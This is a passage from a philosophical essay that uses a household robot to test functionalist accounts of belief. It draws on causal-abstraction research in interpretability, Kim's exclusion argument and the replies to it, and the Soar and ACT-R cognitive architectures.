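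Every swap of this kind works, because *p* and *q* can only be 0 or 1 and the table covers all four combinations. Interventions that force a unit to a value it never takes in normal operation can fail. If someone forces the first hidden unit to 300 while the second pair differs, Y is 299 − 0.99 × 301, or 1.01, and the network gives the wrong answer, "no". The definition allows τ to leave out such values, which seems reasonable, since a person might also stop reasoning sensibly if someone drove one of her neurons far beyond its normal range.

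### Parts that appear only after translation

Networks that learn a task are rarely organised this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network that solves the same task but has no groups of units matching B₁ and B₂. The match appeared only after researchers rotated the space of activity in a layer. If we plot the activity of two units as a point on a graph, rotating the space means measuring that point along new axes, each of which mixes the two units. An intervention can then change the value along one new axis without changing the value along the other.

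Geiger and colleagues' definition therefore has two steps. We first translate the system's variables into new ones without losing information, then group the new variables to match the algorithm. This is much more flexible than requiring separate regions, but it may be too flexible. One of their circuits illustrates the problem, and we can adapt it to the robot.

An owner tells a robot either to seek a cup or to avoid it, and the cup is either in the kitchen or in the study. One part of the robot stores the instruction. Another works out a destination directly from the instruction and the camera image, and drives the robot there. No part stores the cup's location. But if the robot is seeking the cup and heading for the kitchen, we can infer that it "believes" the cup is there. If it is avoiding the cup and heading for the kitchen, it "believes" the cup is in the study. We can therefore translate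 each pair of instruction and destination into a pair of desire and belief without losing any information. In the translated model, the desire and the belief jointly determine the destination.

This is close to how people attribute beliefs to one another, by asking what someone must believe to act as she does, given what she wants. But the interventions are odd. Changing the stored instruction has no effect on the wheels. To change the translated desire from "seek" to "avoid", an engineer would also have to rewire the part that picks the destination. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept such cases as implementation, since the translation tells us how to control the system, but they doubt that it gives a good explanation of what the system does.

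### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the translation, the test is almost empty. Any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, as long as five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all strings of text can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
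3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values produced by actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. The proof constructs a translation in which each new variable is enough to identify the layer's whole state. If we then replace one variable with its value from another run, we usually get a combination that no input would produce. The translation must still map this combination to a pattern of activity, and we can choose a pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The translation therefore carries out the algorithm itself, much as the programmers of Block's conversation machine did its thinking.

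Sutter and colleagues tested whether such translations exist in practice, using four language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. The proposed algorithm records in one inner variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other name. The researchers trained a flexible, non-linear translation on a million interventions. They then measured its interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of new interventions after which the model gave the same answer as the algorithm.

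Randomly initialised models, which had not yet learned anything, reached an accuracy of 100% at all four sizes. The theorem does not apply to these models, because they can't do the task and so violate the fifth assumption. The result is worse for the method than the theorem is, since it credits an algorithm for a task to models that are incapable of the task. (It is not quite universal. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on five other versions of the largest model, they found no good translation for one of them, perhaps because of how they trained the translation.)

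The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the translation it describes. In the task with two pairs of objects, one proposed algorithm copied the first object and did everything else in a single step. The non-linear translation scored only about 50% for this algorithm, although Sutter and colleagues got above 99% on the training data when they reduced that data to 1,000 examples.

### Linear maps

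One natural restriction is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a task with three pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match, checks whether the second and third both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another checks the second pair alone, then whether either of the others matches. The two algorithms always give the same answers. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, so they knew which algorithm each network used.

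| Algorithm the network learned to use | Linear accuracy for that algorithm | Linear accuracy for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Two combined checks | About 100% | About 75% |
| Second pair checked alone | About 100% | About 65% |

With non-linear translations, the difference almost disappeared. Linear translations thus distinguished two ways of doing the task that behaviour alone could not.

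However, networks don't have to store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences, which encode a symbol in the direction of an activity pattern and the symbol's place in the sequence in the pattern's size. They know of no similar case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but one might turn up. Linear translations can also perform some of the computation themselves, since they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did. And whether a translation is linear depends on which variables we start with. The activities of a neural network's units are the obvious choice, but it is hard to say what the variables would be for a rock.

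In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) consider matching a proposed algorithm necessary but not sufficient for implementing it. They instead test whether two networks work in the same way, without specifying how they work. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sorted the numbers and two that counted them, and built 100 networks for each. Their method tests whether linear comparisons of inner activity can tell two sets of networks apart, and gives 1 if they can't and 0 if they always can. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method could help to decide whether two robots share a functional organisation, though it also relies on linear comparisons.

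### Simplicity and new cases

We could also allow any translation but prefer simple ones. In the largest Pythia model, a complex translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Simpler non-linear translations reached a perfect score only later in training, and the scores of linear ones roughly followed the model's performance. This suggests that a simple translation's success depends more on the model and less on the translation itself. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler translation.

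Testing the translation on new cases seems more promising. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but used names from the translation's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested entirely different names, the non-linear translation failed on the randomly initialised model but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where a linear translation also did reasonably well. This test distinguished the model that could do the task from the one that could not, without assuming that information is stored linearly.

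Geiger and colleagues also emphasise new cases, because we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in situations we haven't observed. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by using the three equality tests, she should also manage shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we should conclude that she was using a narrower method. It is hard to decide how different the new cases have to be. The translation for the random model still worked on new sentences but failed on new names.

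### Whether the robot contains the belief

The claim "the robot contains the belief that the cup is in the kitchen" is incomplete until we say which translations we allow. If we allow all of them, the claim is true of practically any sufficiently complex system that behaves in the right way, and functionalism reduces to behaviourism. If we restrict them suitably, the claim is about the inside of the robot and could easily be false.

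These results pose little problem for the engineer who rewrites the map entry. She knew which charges stood for "study" before she changed them, so she could not have adjusted the translation to fit the robot's behaviour. Someone who has to learn the translation from a trained network should fit it on some of the robot's trips and test it on others. If changing the same inner variable also changes what the robot says when its owner asks where the cup is, we have a much better reason to call that variable a belief.

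A belief must also be capable of being false. According to Geiger and colleagues, something represents a property only if it carries information about the property that the system uses, and can also misrepresent the property. The last condition is a problem for a theory based on fitting models to systems. Suppose the robot sometimes fetches a blue bowl by mistake. Under a simple model, it falsely believes that there is a cup in the kitchen. Under a more complex model, which fits its behaviour better, it correctly believes that there is a cup or a blue bowl there. To say that the robot is mistaken, we have to prefer the simpler model even though it fits less well.

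Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler model may predict new behaviour better, or that the larger system may treat the outcome as an error and correct it. If the robot puts the bowl down and keeps looking, that is some evidence that it had mistaken the bowl for a cup.

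## The exclusion argument and the replies to it

Suppose an engineer has found a memory entry that plays the role of a belief about the cup, and has confirmed in new cases that the robot goes to whatever location the entry records for the cup. Jaegwon Kim would still have doubted that the belief, as functionalists usually understand it, causes the wheels to turn. The entry is a pattern of charge, and that pattern and the rest of the circuitry are enough to turn the wheels, so there seems to be nothing left for the belief to cause.

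Kim developed this argument over many years, most fully in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). He aimed it at non-reductive physicalism, the popular view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. Functionalists hold a view of this kind if they take a belief to be a role, rather than the state that fills it, and think that only physical states fill such roles.

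### Kim's premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental properties depend on physical properties but are not identical to them.
3. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives two grounds for thinking that physical causes are always sufficient. The first comes from the history of physics. Descartes thought that the mind could change the direction in which bodies move without changing their total amount of motion. Leibniz held that the total momentum of a set of bodies, which includes direction, stays the same however they interact, and he concluded that the mind cannot intervene. The second is that neuroscientists have traced much behaviour to brain processes.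 The sufficiency of physical causes is hard to dispute for the robot, because an engineer can follow the current from the memory chip to the motors without finding a gap.

The encyclopedia compares the way the mental depends on the physical to the way a dot-matrix picture of the Mona Lisa depends on its dots. The dots determine the picture, and nobody can alter the picture without altering some dots. The usual reason for denying that mental states are identical to physical states is multiple realisation, the idea that different physical states can realise the same mental state. For example, a robot with a magnetic memory could have the same belief as a human.

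Kim's ban on second causes allows for coincidences. A house may burn down because someone drops a lit match in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof. But the robot's belief and its pattern of charge are not two independent processes that happen to meet at the wheels. (The ban also leaves ordinary chains of causes alone. An earlier camera image and the present pattern of charge can both be sufficient for the trip, because one led to the other.)

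It follows that the pattern of charge causes the wheels to turn and the belief does not. The third premise excludes only a second sufficient cause, so the belief might still be a partial cause. Kim rules this out with a stronger version of the premise, on which an event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, partial or sufficient.

Beliefs would not cause other beliefs either. Yates (2012), in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion*, compares causing a mental state without causing its physical basis to relieving a headache without affecting the brain. To produce a belief about the best route, the robot's belief about the cup has to produce that second belief's physical basis, which already has a sufficient physical cause.

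The claim that beliefs never cause other beliefs is hard to accept. A machine that prints syllogisms at random might print a million invalid ones and then, by luck, a valid one with true premises. We would not credit it with knowing the conclusion, partly because the premises did not cause it to print the conclusion. If the same is true of our beliefs, it is difficult to see how our own reasoning could give us knowledge.

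### Identifying the belief with its realizer

Kim's own solution was to identify each belief with its realizer, separately for each kind of system. If the robot's belief is its pattern of charge, the wheels' motion has one cause described in two ways, so there is no second cause to exclude. He reluctantly made an exception for the felt quality of experience.

The drawback is that "believing that the cup is in the kitchen" no longer names one property that physically different systems share. Yates thinks it very implausible that everyone who likes roast chestnuts shares a physical property. If they don't, then on this view liking roast chestnuts is not a single property, though each person who likes them is in some physical state that we call by that name. Kim defended this position with a principle he called Alexander's dictum, that to be real is to have causal powers. A property shared by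 the charged and magnetic robots would have no powers beyond those of its realizers, so Kim would keep the word but deny that the property exists. He would probably have to deny the property of being a neuron too, but not the property of being H₂O, because that is identical to one particular physical structure.

The physical basis of a belief can also change within a single system. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jennie, who has believed since she was three that a certain breakfast cereal is yummy, although the neural basis of her belief has changed slightly over the years. The changes are more drastic in computers, because software moves data around. If the robot's belief is a pattern at one address, the robot loses that belief and acquires another each time the data moves, although its behaviour stays the same. Kim could identify the belief at each moment with whatever pattern fills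 the role then. That is consistent, but it gives up the idea that one kind of system has one physical state for each belief.

### Accepting both causes

Some philosophers, whom *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* calls conciliationists, accept that an action has both a mental and a physical cause and deny that this is a problem. By contrast, Stephen Schiffer, quoted in an encyclopedia entry on mental causation, found it hard to believe that God is "such a bad engineer" as to give each of our movements two causes.

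Conciliationists answer that, given how the rest of the robot works, it cannot have the pattern without having the belief, so we can't ask what the pattern would have done alone. When two assassins shoot the same person, by contrast, either bullet would have killed him without the other. If every death involved two assassins who had never met, we would want an explanation of the coincidence. Karen Bennett concludes that the robot's case is not overdetermination, while Jesper Kallestrup is willing to call it a harmless kind of overdetermination. Theodore Sider objects to the picture behind Kim's premise, in which causal work is "a kind of fluid divided among the potential causes of an effect".

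I think this answers the worry about coincidence fairly easily, but it does less to show that the belief contributes anything. With the fire and the melting wax, we could blow away the smoke, keep the heat, and see whether the wax still melted. But nobody can remove the belief, leave the pattern and its surroundings unchanged, and see whether the wheels still turn.

### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that the physical state may be the wrong cause because it is too specific. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a crimson target and pecks at it. Being crimson was sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's reasoning the target's redness had no effect. But it seems wrong to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Yablo requires causes to be proportional to their effects, which means including what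 the effect needed and leaving out what it did not. By this standard, the robot went to the kitchen because it believed the cup was there, and the exact pattern of charge, like the exact shade of red, is more specific than the effect required.

Yablo took the comparison with colour literally. Red is a determinable property and crimson is one of its determinates, a more specific way of being red, and he thought physical states were likewise determinates of mental ones. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that determinates of one determinable exclude each other, as nothing can be both crimson and scarlet all over. But a robot could store the cup's location both as a pattern of charge and as a magnetic backup, and would then have two realizers of one belief at once. The objection seems fair, though proportionality can be kept without the theory of determinables.

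### Changing the belief and its basis together

James Woodward, who defines causes in terms of interventions, replied to Kim in a 2008 paper on mental causation and neural mechanisms. On his view, the belief is a cause because changing it changes where the robot goes.

His main example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded from single neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach. List and Menzies report in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that a program could use these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. If the monkey's neurons had fired in a slightly different order but at the same rates, it would presumably have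 had the same intention and reached for the same target.

Michael Baumgartner replied in 2009 that Woodward's own rules do not allow this conclusion. To test whether a drug cures people, we must make sure that giving it does not also affect them by some other route, such as their expectations. Likewise, an intervention on the robot's belief must affect the wheels only through the belief. But changing the belief always changes its physical basis, which also affects the wheels. No proper intervention on the belief is therefore possible, so by Woodward's definition the belief is not a cause.

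Woodward replied that we should not have to hold a mental state's physical basis fixed when testing whether the state has effects, because the state cannot change unless its basis does. Similarly, nobody could change total cholesterol while holding fixed all its components, which include "good" and "bad" cholesterol. Lowering the total may protect the heart if the bad kind falls but may not if the good kind does, so lowering total cholesterol has no single predictable result. Likewise, an intervention on a belief is informative only if its effects are much the same however we carry it out.

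Baumgartner replied that the relaxed rules leave open whether the belief steers the robot or only the belief's physical basis does. He is right that every possible intervention would have the same results on either hypothesis. Whether this matters depends on what we think causation is. If being a cause consists only in what would happen under interventions, the two hypotheses do not differ in any further way, but Kim thought they did.

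### A belief with two possible realizers

List and Menzies replace Yablo's proportionality with an exact condition. A property F makes a difference to a property G if and only if both of these are true:

(i) F □→ G

(ii) ¬F □→ ¬G

The symbol ¬ means "not", and "A □→ C" means that, of the situations in which A is true, C is true in all those most like the actual one. Suppose a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails (i), because 100 mg would not have cured her. "Exactly 150 mg" fails (ii), because 200 mg would also have cured her. "At least 150 mg" satisfies both conditions.

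Now suppose that the robot can store the cup's location in either of two memory banks, A and B, and uses whichever is free. Today the entry is in bank A. The third column below describes a robot whose route planner can read both banks. In the last column, the planner's connection to bank B has come loose, although the robot can still read that bank when someone asks where the cup is. (If nothing in the robot could read the entry, it would hardly count as a belief.)

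| Where the "kitchen" entry is | Robot has the belief | Robot goes, both banks connected | Robot goes, bank B disconnected from planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither bank | No | No | No |

When both banks work, the robot goes if it has the belief and stays if it does not, so the belief makes a difference to the trip. Having the entry in bank A specifically does not make a difference, because if the entry had not been there, it might well have been in bank B, and the robot would still have gone. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the opposite of what Kim expected.

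With bank B disconnected, the result reverses. The robot can have the belief and stay where it is, so the belief fails (i), and having the entry in bank A makes the difference instead. Likewise, for a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson, the target's being crimson makes the difference, not its being red.

The reversal depends on how easily the entry could have been in bank B. Suppose the robot uses bank B only after bank A has burnt out, which is a remote possibility. In all the most similar situations in which the robot has the belief, the entry is in bank A and the robot goes. If the entry were not in bank A, the robot would not go. Both the belief and the use of bank A then make a difference, and neither excludes the other. List and Menzies conclude that Kim's exclusion principle, once we understand causes as difference-makers, is true of some systems and false of others, so we have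 to examine a particular system to find out whether the principle holds for it.

The result requires List and Menzies to count situations as equally close to the actual one if they differ only in ways that do not matter. David Lewis rejected this assumption, holding that no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself. On his view, (i) is automatically true whenever F and G both occur, and the belief would pass the test even with bank B disconnected. The assumption seems sensible for the robot, since it is a matter of luck which bank was free, but someone has to decide which differences matter.

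Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that Kim relies on a tendentious conception of causation, but thinks List and Menzies put too much weight on whether an effect is sensitive to how its cause is realised. A reductionist can object instead that the property of having the entry in bank A or bank B passes the difference-making test as well as the belief does. The test can show that having the entry in bank A is too specific to be the cause, but it cannot show that the right cause is mental rather than a long physical disjunction. That requires a further reason to reject the disjunction, such as Haug's point that it is full of irrelevant detail.

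Kim would have objected that List and Menzies were using a different notion of causation. He meant production, in which the cause generates its effect, and he thought this was a stronger relation than making a difference. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is, and that if it only means the cause is enough for the effect in a wide range of circumstances, it is not causation. For example, a man who takes contraceptive pills will not get pregnant, whatever the circumstances, but the pills are not the cause.

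### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accept more of Kim's view. In a 1990 paper, they consider a sealed flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular group of molecules struck the glass hard enough to break a bond. The boiling did not strike the glass, but it practically guaranteed that some group of molecules would. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling "programs for" the cracking, by analogy with a computer program that ensures a result while the circuits produce it.

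In the same way, the robot's belief ensures that some physical state will steer it to the kitchen. If we mention only the pattern of charge, we leave out that a different pattern would also have steered it there. Jackson and Pettit therefore call the belief causally relevant but not causally efficacious.

Kim thought this reply conceded his point, and it does seem to, because it makes the belief informative about the causes without making it one of them. A program explanation also may not be able, on its own, to answer Davidson's question of whether the robot went for the cup or to charge. Either reason might have been enough to ensure a trip, so we would have to know which underlying state actually produced the currents in the motors.

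### Yates on causal work

Yates accepts that beliefs make a difference, and even List and Menzies's account of causation between events. But he denies that this answers Kim, who asked what causal work mental properties do. On his view, a property does causal work by grounding how things are disposed to behave in various circumstances.

A vase is fragile, or disposed to shatter when hit hard enough, because of the way its atoms bond. Its fragility passes the difference-making test, since the vase would have survived without it. The exact bonding fails the test, since the vase would have been just as fragile if its atoms had bonded slightly differently. But the work in question is making the vase fragile, and its fragility cannot do that because nothing grounds itself, so making a difference is not enough for doing causal work.

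Yates argues that functional properties are dispositions too, though complicated ones. Wanting something means, among other things, being in a state that would lead you to try to get it, given the rest of your psychology. The pattern of charge produces its effects by giving the robot such dispositions, and the belief consists in having them. If so, the conciliationists cannot say that the belief inherits its causal role from its realizer, because the belief is part of how the realizer produces its effects.

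Yates gives the belief a different role, which he explains with a home-made mousetrap. One terminal of a million-volt battery is wired to a thin copper sheet, and a wire from the other terminal ends one centimetre below it. A mouse that weighs more than 100 grams bends the sheet until it touches the wire and completes the circuit. If the copper sheet breaks and the owner has only a thick piece of aluminium, he can file it down until it bends by one centimetre under the same force. The trap works with any part that bends this way and conducts well. The atoms of the metal matter because they make the sheet bend this way, and the trap can shock mice because its parts have these dispositions.

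Yates calls this upwards causation. The dispositions of the parts ground the disposition of the whole directly, while the atoms ground it only through the parts' dispositions. In the robot, the charges give the memory entry its tendency to send "kitchen" to the planner. Combined with the tendencies of the goal and the planner, this tendency makes the robot disposed to go to the kitchen when someone asks for a cup. An engineer who replaces the chip has to match the entry's tendencies but not its charges.

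This describes well how people build and repair machines. But someone who follows Kim may deny that the robot has any dispositions beyond those of its particles, which would leave the belief nothing to ground. Yates replies that fragility is real because it makes a difference to whether a vase breaks. Since this reply relies on difference-making, his account adds to List and Menzies's without replacing it. It also gives the belief a different causal role, which is to help make the robot the sort of thing that goes to the kitchen on request. The trip itself depends on the belief only in the sense that Yates had already granted to List and Menzies.

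### Software events and the bottom level

If Kim's argument works for beliefs, it seems to work for everything else that depends on physics without being identical to some part of it. Suppose someone types a word into a document, the line becomes too long, and the last word moves to the next line. The charges in the computer were sufficient for the new display, so the argument would imply that the line's length had no effect, although we would ordinarily say that it made the word move.

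Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley, in a 2003 paper on virtual machines and consciousness, hold that it did have an effect. A virtual machine, in their sense, is a running system, such as a word processor or a chess program, that we describe by its data and operations rather than its circuits. They argue that events in virtual machines cause both one another and physical events, and that programmers rely on this when they design or debug software. A programmer who wants to know why a word moved looks for the rule about long lines. Engineers also work to preserve these causal relations when the physical details change, for example by adding circuits that correct bit errors. In List and Menzies's terms, they make the effects insensitive to how the software is realised.

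This is a good argument against anyone who says that software does nothing. Kim can avoid that claim by identifying each software event with a physical event in the machine where it occurs. He would then face the same difficulty he faces with beliefs, since the same document can be open on two very different computers.

Ned Block took the point further in a 2003 paper. If the pattern of charge replaces the belief as a cause, then the arrangement of electrons should replace the pattern, and whatever underlies electrons should replace that arrangement. Physicists do not know whether there is a lowest level. If there isn't one, causal powers drain away forever and nothing causes anything.

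Kim replied that his argument does not carry over from things of one size to things of another. A belief and its realizer are properties of the same system, but a whole object can have powers that none of its parts has, as a ten-kilogram table has a mass that none of its particles has. According to Yates, Kim thought that multiple realisation stops at some level. From that level down, each property is identical to some structure at the level below, even if the levels never end, so neither excludes the other as a cause. Holubenko argues that none of Block's objections defeats Kim's argument.

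Kim's reply stops causal powers from draining to ever lower levels if multiple realisation ends at some level, but that level may be far below the robot's memory. A memory cell counts as charged when its charge exceeds a threshold, and many different arrangements of electrons exceed it, so "this pattern of charge" is also multiply realised. If multiple realisation prevents the belief from turning the wheels, it should also prevent the pattern from turning them, and the cause that Kim puts in place of the belief would have to be far more specific than anything an engineer would mention.

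### Whether it matters what a belief is about

Even if beliefs survive the threat from the states that underlie them, they face another. Two robots of the same make work in identical houses, and their memory chips contain exactly the same pattern. But one robot's belief is about the cup in its own kitchen, and the other's is about a different cup. Many philosophers, influenced by Putnam's later work, think that what a belief is about generally depends on the believer's surroundings and history. The robot's wheels respond only to what is inside it, so it is unclear how what its belief is about can matter to its movements.

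Baumgartner's problem was that nobody can change a belief while holding its physical basis fixed, but with the two robots we can. If they had started out in each other's houses, each would have had the same pattern but a belief about the other cup, and the wheels would have turned just as they did. The content of the belief therefore seems not to cause the movement.

Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, recognises that his own principle of proportionality seems to make this worse. If causes should leave out unneeded detail about neurons, then it seems they should also leave out unneeded detail about the outside world. He answers that this perverts the principle and would destroy all causal relations. His answer has some merit, because almost any cause we mention includes some detail that wasn't needed for the effect. Which details are relevant also depends on which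 effect we want to explain. Both robots' wheels made the same turns, but only one robot went to fetch the cup in the first house, and the difference between their beliefs is relevant to that.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske suggested that content is a structuring cause of behavior. He distinguished the triggering cause of an event, which makes it happen when it does, from its structuring cause, which explains why the trigger has that effect. In an example he used later, a general turns the key in his car and a bomb goes off. Turning the key triggered the explosion, and the structuring cause was a terrorist's earlier wiring of the bomb to the ignition.

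Suppose the robot learned to look for cups by trial and error instead of being programmed to do so. One of its inner signals comes on when its camera has seen a cup in the kitchen. At first the signal has no connection with the wheels. Trips to the kitchen succeed when the signal is on and mostly fail when it is off, so training gradually links the signal to the movements that take the robot there. After training, the signal's voltage alone triggers those movements. But the signal is connected to the wheels because it indicated where the cup was. If it had indicated where the toaster was, training would not have linked it to fetching cups.

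This gives content a causal role that does not compete with that of the voltages, because the two explain different things. But it explains why the robot has the connection, which is a matter of its past, whereas we wanted to know why it went to the kitchen this afternoon. Dretske replied that behaviour is the whole process in which an inner state produces a movement, not just the movement, so explaining why the state produces the movement explains the behaviour. Even so, an exact copy of the trained robot, switched on for the first time today, would make the same trip without that history. Dretske would have to say that the copy's movements do not yet have an explanation of this kind.

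The household robot is a less favourable case, because its builders programmed the connection between the map entry and the wheels based on what they took the entry to mean. The entry's meaning therefore affected the robot's behaviour through their beliefs, not through anything the robot had learned. New beliefs raise a further question, because a trained robot that sees a cup in the attic for the first time has no history of successful trips there. It may still have learned a general way of using location entries to plan routes. Dretske's explanation could then apply to that general connection, with the new entry supplying the destination, provided the robot stores locations in a form the same planner can reuse.

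## Soar and ACT-R as theories of the human mind

A robot can use a new belief about where a cup is only if one part of the robot stores locations and another part finds the right one when it is needed. A cognitive architecture specifies the fixed parts that store and find beliefs, whatever the belief or task. Allen Newell, who co-created the Soar architecture, asked how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its architecture.

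### Newell's knowledge level

Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, describes an agent by its goals, the actions it can perform and what it knows. One law governs its behaviour, which Newell calls the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. A robot that has the goal of fetching a cup, and knows that the cup is in the kitchen and how to get there, will go to the kitchen. We can predict this without knowing how the robot stores its goal or its knowledge.

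Newell adds further principles for harder cases. For example, an agent prefers an action that serves two of its goals over an action that serves only one. If the cup and the charging dock are both in the kitchen, the trip serves both goals, and Davidson's question of which goal the robot acted on has no answer at the knowledge level.

Sometimes the knowledge level yields no prediction. Newell's example is a story by Frank Stockton in which a princess knows that one door hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival, and must signal to her lover which one to open. We could know everything she knows and wants and still not know which door she chose. Newell calls the knowledge level "radically incomplete" for this reason.

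Newell recognised that his knowledge level was close to Dennett's intentional stance, but he thought the level was a fact about the system and not just a way of looking at it. When programmers say that a program took a step because it knew the distributive law, he takes them to be making the causal claim that some structure in the program holds the law and helped to select the step.

However, Newell denies that the structure alone is the knowledge. A chess player who looks at a position can work out whether the queen can take a pawn now, whether it could next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on without obvious limit. No finite memory could list all of this in advance. Knowledge therefore corresponds to stored structures together with the processes that draw conclusions from them. At the knowledge level, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Nobody actually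 does, but Newell accepts this as an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone can find his own bedroom, but badly for predicting whether he remembers a telephone number he has just looked up.

In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell argued that an architecture is what allows a physical system to approximate the knowledge level, and that a system is intelligent to the extent that it does so. If people approximated it perfectly, their behaviour would depend only on their goals and knowledge, and we could learn nothing about their architecture by watching them. Psychologists who want to test an architecture therefore look at where people are slow, forgetful or prone to error.

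### Soar's decision cycle on the robot

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, says that Soar rests on the hypothesis that there are enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture how the human mind functions. This is a functionalist hypothesis. Soar's working memory holds the agent's current perceptions, goals and intermediate conclusions. Soar's skills are production rules, each of which acts when its condition matches the contents of working memory. Many of these rules concern operators, which are possible actions such as turning, going to another room or looking something up in long-term memory.

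On the robot, one cycle might go as follows:

1. **Input.** New camera data and anything the robot has just retrieved from long-term memory enter working memory. It now contains the robot's position in the living room, the goal of fetching the cup, and the cup's location in the kitchen.
2. **Elaboration.** Rules add conclusions that follow from these contents, for example that the cup is out of reach.
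3. **Proposal.** One rule proposes going to the kitchen, because the goal is to fetch something that is there. Another proposes going to the dock, which in this house is in the study, because the battery is half empty.
4. **Comparison.** Further rules create preferences among the proposed operators. One of them ranks errands above charging unless the battery is nearly flat.
5. **Selection.** A fixed procedure goes through the preferences and chooses going to the kitchen.
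6. **Application.** Rules for the chosen operator create a command for the motors, Soar sends it, and the cycle begins again.

Laird treats the second, third and fourth steps as one phase because their rules all fire in parallel until no more match.

Soar keeps conclusions from this phase only as long as the grounds for them hold. When the robot gets close enough to the cup, Soar automatically removes "the cup is out of reach" from working memory. It also withdraws a proposal to move forward as soon as something blocks the way. The results of applying an operator, by contrast, stay until a later step changes them. If the robot is counting cups, it keeps its count when it looks away. This is a sensible way to treat beliefs, since some of ours depend on present evidence and others record what has already happened.

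Soar also lets an engineer answer Davidson's question. Suppose the dock is in the kitchen after all. She can list the rules that contributed to choosing the kitchen and the working memory contents they matched. If all those rules tested the battery level and none tested the goal of fetching the cup, the robot went there to charge, although it also wanted the cup. She can check this by deleting each goal in turn and rerunning the decision.

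### An impasse and the rule it leaves behind

The cycle reaches what Laird calls an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, when preferences don't decide among several proposed operators, or when no rule can directly carry out the selected operator. Laird's example of the third is a robot that selects the operator "fetch". No single rule can carry out "fetch", so Soar creates a substate, a temporary workspace within working memory, where other rules propose smaller operators, such as noting the current location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and coming back.

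The robot might also have to choose between two doors out of the living room, one to the hall and one to the dining room. If its rules propose both and prefer neither, Soar creates a substate in which the robot can use the same decision cycle to work out where each route leads. The robot retrieves its map from long-term memory and finds that the hall leads to the kitchen and the dining room is a dead end. It then adds a preference for the hall to the original state, which breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the substate.

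Soar learns from this by a process called chunking. It traces the result back through the rules that produced it, and finds which contents of the original state they depended on. Those contents become the condition of a new rule:

*If the goal is to fetch something from the kitchen, the robot is in the living room, and going into the hall and going into the dining room are both proposed, prefer the hall.*

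The next time the robot faces this choice, the rule fires immediately and there is no impasse. (*CogRec*, a 2025 design for AI agents, puts a language model's answer in place of the robot's own reasoning and then lets chunking store it, as *CogRec* (2025) explains.)

Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that this kind of learning leaves out intermediate steps, including retrievals from long-term memory. With the new rule, the robot therefore chooses the hall without consulting the map. If an engineer changes the map so that the hall no longer leads to the kitchen, the robot will still choose the hall. The rule exists because of the map, but the engineer might conclude that the map had never affected the robot's choice of door. In Dretske's terms, the map entry has changed from a triggering cause to a structuring cause.

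Soar can use a new rule as soon as it has stored it, but people probably don't learn in quite this way. Laird reports that, to model human skill learning closely, he and his colleagues had to change Soar so that it used a rule only after learning it several times.

### ACT-R's buffers and retrieval times

ACT-R's developers have mainly tried to explain human behaviour. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes the architecture as having separate modules for vision, hand movements, goals and declarative memory, which stores facts. Each module has one or more buffers, each holding a single chunk, such as "the cup is in the kitchen". (In ACT-R a chunk is a unit of information, whereas in Soar it is a learned rule.) Production rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. Exactly one rule fires on each cycle, which according to the theory takes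 about 50 milliseconds in people.

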